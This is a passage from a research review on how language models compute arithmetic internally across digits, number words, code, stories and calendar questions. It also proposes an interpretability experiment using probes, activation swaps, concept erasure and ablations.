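|---|---|---|
| 37 and 25 | 62 | 62 |
| 41 and 12 | 53 | 62 |

The researchers describe this control but report outcomes only for matching numbers and for random neurons. An answer of 53 would rule out a general signal as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show whether the neurons carried the finished result or the two numbers. An answer of 62 would be the best evidence yet for such a signal.

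The reported repairs also concern only failures on symbols, with code or word problems as the source, so they don't explain why a model fails on a story. The study didn't include number retrieval either, so some of the shared neurons might help a model write 62 even when it only has to repeat the number.

### Number words in three languages

In all three formats above, the answer is a numeral. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* covers the harder case of addition and subtraction written in number words. The researchers paired problems that differed only in their sign, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. For each of 13 models, they estimated which MLP neurons at the last position made the model prefer one answer to the other. The top 1% of neurons by estimated effect formed the circuit for that format.

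| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An intersection over union of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other. Two random circuits would share about 1%, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the important neurons differ. Part of the difference may come from writing the answer. Each prompt included a worked example in its own format, so the models presumably answered in words when the question was in words, and neurons that promote "62" need not also promote "sixty".

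A model's use of the digit circuit also predicted which problems it would solve. When the circuit had almost no effect on a problem written in words, accuracy was close to zero. When it had a large effect, the model often succeeded but could still fail. The correlation was modest, with a median of 0.38 in English, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in success. A check that replaced the activations directly gave a positive correlation in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format.

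Differences in accuracy between formats do not explain the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers chose problems so that the model solved exactly 80% in each format. The circuit found in any format predicted success in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. A digit circuit derived only from problems the model got wrong had little or no predictive value.

In these failures, the problem often seems to barely engage the shared circuit, rather than engaging it and producing a slightly wrong result. One could call that a "wrong state" too, but the cause must lie earlier, in whatever determines whether the problem engages the shared neurons.

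### Turning a story into an operation

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out what to calculate, then calculate it. Cheng and colleagues measured these two abilities separately. One of their examples asks how much Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. They had models solve the problem, evaluate 12 × (50/60), or write that expression without evaluating it. In another version, letters replaced the numbers and the right response was x × (y/60).

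One study tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Without written reasoning, the models were better at writing the expression for a problem than at evaluating it. Letting four of the models reason in writing first raised their accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points at evaluating expressions, but by only 6.7 points at writing expressions with letters.

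The comparison favours writing expressions, because a model can work out each part of an expression as it writes, whereas it has to evaluate a calculation of up to eight steps before its first token. Still, the results show that a wrong answer to a story does not necessarily mean the model misunderstood it.

To see whether the same steps occur inside a single prediction, Cheng and colleagues wrote 3,600 simple problems from 1,200 templates. They paired stories with the same numbers but different operations. In one, someone with 5 items "buys" 3 more, so the answer is 8. In the other, someone "eats" 3, so the answer is 2. They ran the model on the second story, replaced one activation with its value from the first, and calculated

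effect = (D(patched) − D(eats)) / (D(buys) − D(eats))

where D is the logit of 8 minus the logit of 2. A score of 1 means that the single activation restored the addition completely. In Llama 3 8B, the effect began to rise at around layer 13. Words for the operation, such as "plus" and "add", became more likely in the logit lens at the same depth.

The swaps described earlier, which moved an operation but not its numbers from one story to another, also worked when the two stories had unrelated wording. Multiplication and division also transferred to addition stories. The operation signal at layers 13 and 14 is therefore not specific to one verb or one type of story.

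However, every prompt in these swaps was a story. Cheng and colleagues did not insert the signal from "5 + 3 =" into a story about subtraction. It remains unknown whether a plus sign and "buys 25 more" produce the same signal or different signals that later neurons treat alike.

### Different routes to shared neurons

The finding that formats share neurons seems to conflict with two earlier results. Kisako and colleagues' classifier labelled word problems as language at every layer, and the subgraph that Mamidanna and colleagues found for symbols fails on stories and code. All three results make sense if the model parses each format differently, then processes them all in a shared late stage.

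As discussed earlier, the classifier may have separated equations from prose by vocabulary alone. A few hundred neurons could still perform the same arithmetic in both equations and stories, even though the classifier groups the stories with other prose.

The subgraph's failure is also compatible with shared neurons. A story's numbers may never reach the last position in the subgraph, whereas the tests of shared neurons left every attention head in place. Mamidanna and colleagues' explanation, that stories need further components, also places the difference before the final calculation.

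The timing in Llama 3 8B fits this account. The numbers reach the last position at layers 15 and 16 in both stories and bare sums. By layer 19, probes can read the answer in symbols, code and stories.

The evidence for separate parsing is weaker than the evidence for shared neurons. The study of the three formats did not examine attention heads, so it cannot show whether the same heads carry the numbers in each format. The formats may share some of the parsing as well.

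### Months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions extend the comparison, because "What month is six months after August?" has no operator sign and its answer is not a numeral. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the activations of Mistral and Llama models represent weekdays and months in circles. Both models could answer calendar questions but failed at the equivalent sums in modular arithmetic, which wrap around after 7 or 12. Such a model might find the month by moving around the circle, without adding any numbers.

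*Arithmetic in the Wild* presents strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition rather than by moving around a circle of months. To find the month six months after August, the model apparently treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. The addition happens at layer 18, but the circle of months is not detectable at the last position until around layers 22 to 25.

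The researchers established this by swapping a small part of the activation between tasks. They searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one variable, such as the result, and replaced only the part of the vector h that lies along those directions:

h(new) = h + R · Rᵀ(h(source) − h)

In questions about months, 8 directions out of 4,096 were enough to carry most of the information. When the researchers moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February". This kind of swap worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

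The model sometimes added correctly but still gave the wrong month. For example, it answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but swapping its result into a sum could produce 30, which is 20 + 10 (October is the tenth month). Among the month questions it got wrong, 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum. A failure can therefore occur after the shared addition as well as before it.

The calendar tasks also depend on the 28 addition neurons at layer 18 described earlier. The table gives accuracy for one full cycle of each calendar task and for sums of numbers up to 100.

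| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in the layer's MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

Setting the neurons to zero also reduced accuracy on reworded questions, such as one about when a pregnant woman will give birth. The reuse is therefore not specific to one template.

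The weekday swaps are harder to interpret. When the researchers moved a weekday result into a sum, the answer was consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. They adjusted their predictions to match, but in another experiment counting Saturday as 0 worked best, and they have no good explanation for the difference. The ablations are better evidence for weekdays because they do not depend on how the model numbers the days.

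The finding comes from one model, and all the calendar tasks required addition. The researchers did not test whether the 28 neurons also matter for a question such as which month has 28 days, or for backward questions, such as which month is four months before July.

### Additions nobody asked for

Models also add numbers when the text contains no question. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* introduces a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic, the company that made it. They looked for features, which are recurring patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these influence one another.

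For "36+59=", one important feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes sums that end in 5. The same feature also activates on a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasted about 39 minutes. The latest observation had started at minute 6, so minute 45 was a reasonable prediction for its end.

Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature affected the prediction.

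These case studies use individual passages chosen by looking at where the feature was active. They show that an addition feature can work outside explicit sums, but not how often it does.

### A label for the question, or a response to what it requires?

If a model first labelled a prompt as an arithmetic question, and this label switched on the components that calculate, that would explain why "37 + 25 =" leads to an addition. It would not easily explain the citation, which is not a question. The label would also have to apply to "six months after August" but perhaps not to other questions about months.

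To cover all these cases, the gate would have to respond to the need to add two particular quantities, so it would no longer label a type of question. A simpler account is that the adding neurons respond whenever suitable numbers and a cue to add them reach the last position, whatever text they came from. This account also fits the finding that Llama-3.1-8B does worse when asked for a sum "mod 12" than on the equivalent questions about months, even though the "mod" version looks much more like arithmetic.

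A reused feature still depends on earlier processing. As a reader points out in a comment on *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 can be active only if the model has already worked out that it should add such a number. That work must happen in earlier layers, because a transformer cannot return to a layer while predicting the same token. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that heads in layers 13 and 15 carry the amount to add, which is early enough to supply neurons at layer 18. The operation signal that Cheng and colleagues found is also early enough. Both signals carry more specific information about what to compute than an "arithmetic" label would.

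Context can also determine what a model does with a sum after computing it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "(4 + 5) \* 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model use 9 as an intermediate step and answer 27. Similarly, one of the possibilities raised earlier is that a model may add the numbers in "Write 37 + 25 in words" and then suppress 62.

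Most of this evidence concerns addition, and the study of all four operations looked for neurons shared between formats separately for each operation. A mechanism that is shared across formats may not be shared across operations. A model could use one mechanism to add in equations, stories and calendars, and another to multiply in just as many settings, without representing anything common to both operations.

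## What experiment would settle the question?

A study that could settle the question would change the task a model performs on two numbers while keeping the numbers, the notation and the answer type the same. It would run probes, swaps, erasure and ablations on the same prompts in one model, so that researchers could use each result to interpret the others. None of the studies described so far does all of this, but one person with a large graphics card could. Kisako and colleagues took about five hours on a single card to extract the circuit for one task from one model.

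Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a good first choice. It follows instructions and has a single token for each number below 1,000. Earlier studies have removed weights used for mathematics and units used for language from it, and have located addition neurons in its base version. Repeating the study with a model from another family, such as Qwen3-8B, would show how far the result holds.

### The prompts

Each prompt consists of an instruction followed by a body. The body gives two numbers and an operation in one of four formats.

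| Format | Body with addition | Body with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 37 + 25 | 37 − 25 |
| Words | thirty-seven plus twenty-five | thirty-seven minus twenty-five |
| Code | a = 37; b = 25; c = a + b | a = 37; b = 25; c = a − b |
| Story | Mira has 37 stamps and buys 25 more. | Mira has 37 stamps and sells 25. |

The instruction, which comes first, sets the task. With "37 + 25" as the body, the five tasks have these answers:

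| Task | Answer | Needs computing with the numbers? | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the result, in digits | 62 | yes | numeral |
| Calculate the result, in words | sixty-two | yes | number word |
| Repeat the first number, in digits | 37 | no | numeral |
| Spell out the first number | thirty-seven | no | number word |
| Count the digits of the first number | 2 | no | numeral |

Every task occurs in every format and with both operators, so neither the notation nor a plus sign reveals the task. Calculating and repeating each occur with numerals and with number words, so the answer type does not reveal it either. Counting digits is a control because its answer is a numeral that is usually absent from the prompt, but finding it does not require adding or subtracting the two numbers. If the model groups counting with calculating, its signal may mean "produce a new number". The first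 number has to vary in length (7, 37, 137), or the count would always be the same.

Five tasks, four formats and two operations make 40 combinations. With 600 pairs of numbers in each, the study would need 24,000 prompts. A third of the pairs would be for fitting probes and directions, a third for choosing layers and positions, and a third for the final test. A similar separation mattered in Shan's study, where four of the five combinations that passed the first round failed the second.

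The correct answers to the different tasks should start with different tokens. The pair 37 and 2 would be a poor choice, because their sum, "thirty-nine", begins like "thirty-seven". Kisako and colleagues followed this rule in their paired prompts and gave both prompts in a pair the same number of tokens so that their positions lined up.

Difficulty is harder to match. In Kisako and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B solved 77.2% of three-number sums in words but spelled out expressions with 100% accuracy, scored on the first token. A probe could separate such tasks by the model's confidence. The experiment should use numbers that the model handles correctly at least 95% of the time in every combination. It should also include very easy sums, such as 30 + 20, and hard retrieval, such as repeating the fifth number in a list of nine. A probe that labels the hard retrieval as calculation is probably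 detecting difficulty.

Each prompt in the last set contains two numbers but no question or request, such as "The 37 bus stopped at platform 25 and then". The experiment should use this set only for testing.

### Probing across formats and operations

Researchers would first train a linear probe to distinguish calculating from repeating, using additions in digits and code, and only prompts with numeral answers. They would then test it on subtractions in words and stories, with new numbers and a new wording of the instruction, and repeat the experiment with other formats and the other operation held out. A probe that relies on the appearance of equations should fail on the stories, and one that detects addition should do worse on the subtractions.

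The instruction remains a weakness because something in the text has to specify the task. If "calculate" marked the arithmetic prompts in both the training and test sets, a classifier that only counts words would score 100%. Using new wordings in the test set removes that cue, but "evaluate" and "work out" have related meanings, which a probe might pick up from the tokens' starting vectors alone. Training a classifier on the average of those vectors shows how much of the probe's accuracy they could explain.

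A stricter test specifies the task with examples and no instruction:

- 12 + 30 → 42, 8 + 5 → 13, 37 + 25 →
- 12 + 30 → 12, 8 + 5 → 8, 37 + 25 →

These prompts differ only in the answers to the examples. If a probe trained on written instructions also separates these prompts, it cannot be relying on the wording of the instruction.

Another check is to shuffle the labels across whole combinations of task and format, for the reason given in the discussion of probe selectivity. For instance, calculating in digits and repeating in code could form class A, while repeating in digits and calculating in code form class B. The probe may learn this grouping, but it should not carry over to words or stories. A score well above 50% on those formats would suggest a leak between the training and test prompts.

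Sampling error limits how small a difference the study can detect. For an accuracy of 95% on 200 test prompts, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015, or about 1.5 points.

The true accuracy could then plausibly lie between 92% and 98%. A three-point lead over a word-counting classifier would not be convincing, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if the two sets of errors are independent. The uncertainty also grows if the prompts are related. If the 200 prompts were four versions each of 50 pairs of numbers, and all four versions of a pair succeeded or failed together, the standard error of the accuracy would double to 3.1 points.

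### Swapping the signal

The next test is whether the information a probe can read also changes the model's answer. It compares prompts with the same numbers but different instructions, so the task signal does not cancel out as it did in the circuit studies.

1. Take additions from the fitting set. At one layer and position, average the vectors from the calculating prompts and subtract the average from the repeating prompts. Call the difference d.
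2. Run the model on a new prompt that asks it to repeat the first number in "37 + 25 =". Add d at the same layer and position, and check whether the answer moves from 37 to 62.
3. Add the same d when the body is "37 − 25 =".
4. Subtract d from prompts that ask for the result, and check whether the answer moves from 62 to 37.

Step 3 separates a signal for addition from a signal for arithmetic in general, because d comes from additions alone.

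| What d encodes | Answer for 37 + 25 | Answer for 37 − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses at this point | 37 | 37 |
| "Add" | 62 | 62 |
| "Calculate" | 62 | 12 |

An answer of 12 would be strong evidence for a general signal. Because sums are larger than the first number, d might also favour larger numerals, but that would make 12 less likely. The reverse test is to fit d on subtractions and try it on additions.

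The effect can be partial, so the study also needs a continuous measure. Let LD be the logit of 62 minus the logit of 37. Then

recovery = [LD(repeat, with d) − LD(repeat)] / [LD(calculate) − LD(repeat)]

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend logit differences (LD) because they are unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a general expectation of a numeral. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that this metric can give a false positive. In an invented example, LD is −8 when the model repeats and +6 when it calculates. An intervention that only damages the model could make the two logits equal. LD would then be 0 and the recovery 8/14, or 0.57, even though the model had not done the addition. The study should therefore report both logits and check that the logit for 62 is also higher than those for 61 and 63.

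The experiment needs random directions of the same length as d as a control, and at least 99 of them for a p-value as low as 0.01. Random directions are a weak control on their own. When Shan moved an operation from numbers to letters, the intended change had an average recovery of 0.55 and random directions reached only about 0.03, but a change taken from the wrong pair of operations reached 0.29. About half of the effect therefore did not depend on having the right operation. The equivalent control here would be the difference between counting digits and repeating.

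A failed swap at one position would not rule out a signal. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a task, such as putting words in capitals. A probe identified the task perfectly from the vector at the last token of the examples, but replacing that vector did not make the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the vectors at all the example answers in layer 8 made it switch in 94% of tests for one pair of tasks, though the average over 56 pairs was 17%. For the successful pair, inserting the vectors in shuffled positions still worked 55% of the time, so their exact placement accounts for only part of the effect.

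Their single-position results cover the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, but not the final position, where Hendel and colleagues' task vectors worked. The proposed study should start there, and then change every position from the instruction onwards. Each position needs its own d. Replacing whole vectors would overwrite the numbers as well as the task.

Cheng and Zhang also found no transfer between two versions of a letter-counting task, one answered with numerals such as "5" and the other with words such as "five". They concluded that the vectors encode templates for the output rather than the task itself. An experiment could test this for arithmetic by fitting d on prompts with numeral answers and adding it to prompts that ask for number words. If d is a signal to calculate, the output should change from "thirty-seven" to "sixty-two", but if d is a template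 for numerals, the output might change to "37".

Swapping the signal into part of the model can give a different result from swapping it out. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If the model calculates only when two parts both carry the signal (an AND gate), adding it to one part has no effect, but removing it from either part stops the calculation. If one part is enough (an OR gate), adding the signal to either part starts the calculation, but removing it from only one part has no effect.

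### Does the signal start the addition or select the answer?

Even a successful swap would not show whether the signal switches on the adding neurons or only affects whether the model writes their answer, the question raised earlier by "Write 37 + 25 in words". The simplest check is to give the model each instruction and record the 28 addition neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified at layer 18. If the signal switches them on, they should be much less active when the model only has to repeat 37.

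A further check changes the signal and the neurons' output separately. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that ordinary patching does not do this, because changing an earlier component lets the later one recompute its output. They propose measuring all four combinations, holding the later component's output fixed in each. Here are invented values of LD:

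| Task signal | Neurons' output from repeating | Neurons' output from calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | −8 | −1 |
| Calculate | −6 | +6 |

Changing the signal alone adds 2, and changing the neurons' output alone adds 7. If these effects simply added up, changing both would give +1. The contrast is the difference between +6 and +1:

6 − (−6) − (−1) + (−8) = 5

A positive contrast would mean that the neurons' output affects the answer more when the signal indicates that calculation is needed, as it should if the signal helps to select the answer. A contrast near zero would mean that the signal does not change how strongly the neurons' output affects the answer. The signal could still change the output itself, so the study also needs the first check.

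Kadu and colleagues tested how attention heads interact in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with a person's name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the two outputs combined almost additively. This is weak evidence about arithmetic in a larger model.

### Erasing the signal

The swap tests whether the signal can change the answer. Erasing it tests whether the model depends on it. A standard method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which proves that a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about a label exactly when every class has the same average vector. The method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

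x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − x̄)

Here x is the original vector and x̄ is its average over all prompts. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, and P keeps only the direction in which the calculating and repeating prompts differ on average. W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Erasing the signal at one layer may have little effect, because later layers can read the instruction again from earlier tokens. *LEACE* therefore describes erasing at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser after applying the previous ones. Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older method that does more unintended damage raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

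Erasing a choice between two tasks poses a conceptual problem. *LIBERTy* (2026) restricts this kind of erasure to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom in a medical description, and calls it ill-defined for a switch between two alternatives. "Calculate" and "repeat the first number" are two such alternatives, and a model without either instruction has no correct answer to give. It might add the numbers just because the prompt contains a plus sign. Its accuracy on calculating would then stay high even though it had lost the distinction between the tasks.

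The better measure is the gap between the two instructions:

loss of control = 1 − [LD(calculate) − LD(repeat)] after erasure / [LD(calculate) − LD(repeat)] before erasure

In the invented example, the gap before erasure is 6 − (−8) = 14. Suppose that after erasure LD is +5 for calculating and +3 for repeating. The gap is now 2, so the loss of control is 0.86. The model still answers 62 when told to calculate.

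The experiment also needs to check that the eraser works. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses separate data to fit the eraser, train a new probe and test that probe. A linear probe trained on the erased vectors should score about 50%. Other probes should still recover the two numbers, the format and the answer type. If they can't, the erasure has removed too much.

Even a perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. Suppose one entry of the vector is +1 or −1, equally often, in calculating prompts and always 0 in repeating prompts. Its average is 0 for both tasks, so the linear method doesn't change it, but a later neuron could still detect whether the entry is zero. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested how much information survives when sycophancy, gender or safety is erased from the activations of 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters.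 After linear erasure, a fresh nonlinear probe still beat the majority baseline by 18 to 19 points on average. A model that behaves normally after linear erasure may therefore still be using the signal.

The nonlinear method that Avitan and colleagues propose reduced this lead to about zero in most of the 39 combinations of model and concept, while lowering accuracy on a control concept by at most 3 points. It also keeps the vectors the same length, so researchers can put them back into the model. However, they measured its success with one type of probe, and another type might still find the concept. *MUtE* (2026) calls general nonlinear erasure an open challenge. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a method whose theoretical guarantees hold only under stated conditions on the whole population of data. The proposed study should run both linear and nonlinear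 erasure. If neither changes the answer, the case against the signal is stronger but still incomplete.

### A worked double dissociation

The last test is whether calculating and repeating depend on different components. Researchers would patch heads and neurons one at a time between calculating and repeating prompts that contain the same numbers. They would list the components that matter most for each task, leaving out any that appear on both lists, and then ablate each list's components on new prompts. The replacement values should be averages over equal numbers of calculating and repeating prompts, so that they do not favour either task.

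All the accuracies in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Ablation | Calculating (%) | Repeating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 96 | 98 |
| Separate components | Calculating list removed | 30 | 94 |
| Separate components | Repeating list removed | 92 | 35 |
| Fragility alone | Much damage | 30 | 94 |
| Fragility alone | Little damage | 80 | 98 |

In the first scenario, removing the calculating list lowers calculating by 66 points and repeating by 4. Removing the repeating list lowers them by 4 and 63 points. The interaction is the difference between these differences:

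(66 − 4) − (4 − 63) = 62 + 59 = 121 points

With 200 independent prompts behind each figure, its standard error is about 5 points, so chance cannot explain it.

In the second scenario, where calculating is merely more fragile, the interaction is also large, at (66 − 4) − (16 − 0) = 46 points. A large interaction is therefore not enough, and the effects must also cross over, meaning that removing each list mainly hurts its own task. This happens only in the first scenario.

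The same design can fill the gap between the studies of mathematics and language. In this one model, researchers could remove the components on the calculating list and, separately, the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected. After each ablation, they would test the model on bare sums and on sentence openings such as "The keys on the cabinet". Each question should offer two tokens, such as 62 or 61 for a sum and "are" or "is" for a sentence, so that guessing scores 50% on both tests.

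When researchers disable a component, backup components can hide part of the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit of 62 might lower that logit by only 0.6. Holding later components at their original outputs shows the head's direct contribution. Removing the suspected backups as well shows whether the model can still do the task without any of them.

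### What each result would support

Positive results are easier to interpret than failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives three reasons why a patch might have no effect. The inserted value may not fit its new context, another circuit may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on information spread over many activations. Researchers should therefore conclude that the model does not use a signal only after several kinds of intervention have failed.

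| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe works on new numbers but fails on new formats, and swaps work only within one format | The model registers the format, or has a separate signal for each format |
| The probe separates 62 from "sixty-two" but not from 37, and swaps change only numerals into words | The model registers the answer type |
| Counting digits behaves like calculating in both the probe and the swaps | The signal means something broader than arithmetic, such as "produce a new number" |
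| The probe works on new formats, operations and wordings, but swaps at many positions and both kinds of erasure have no more effect than the controls | Task type is decodable, with no evidence that the model uses it |
| The signal from additions gives 62 for both 37 + 25 and 37 − 25 | The model represents addition, but this signal does not represent arithmetic in general |
| The signal from additions gives 62 for 37 + 25 and 12 for 37 − 25 in every format, and erasing it closes the gap between the instructions | A general signal for arithmetic controls behaviour |
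| The addition neurons respond to the numbers and operator after either instruction, and only changes specific to one operation alter the answer | Distributed triggering, in which the right inputs start the calculation without a general signal |
| The ablations cross over, and the calculating list matters in all four formats | Calculation has specialised components that serve every format, with or without a general signal |
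| Every ablation hurts calculating at least as much as repeating | Fragility is enough to explain the damage |
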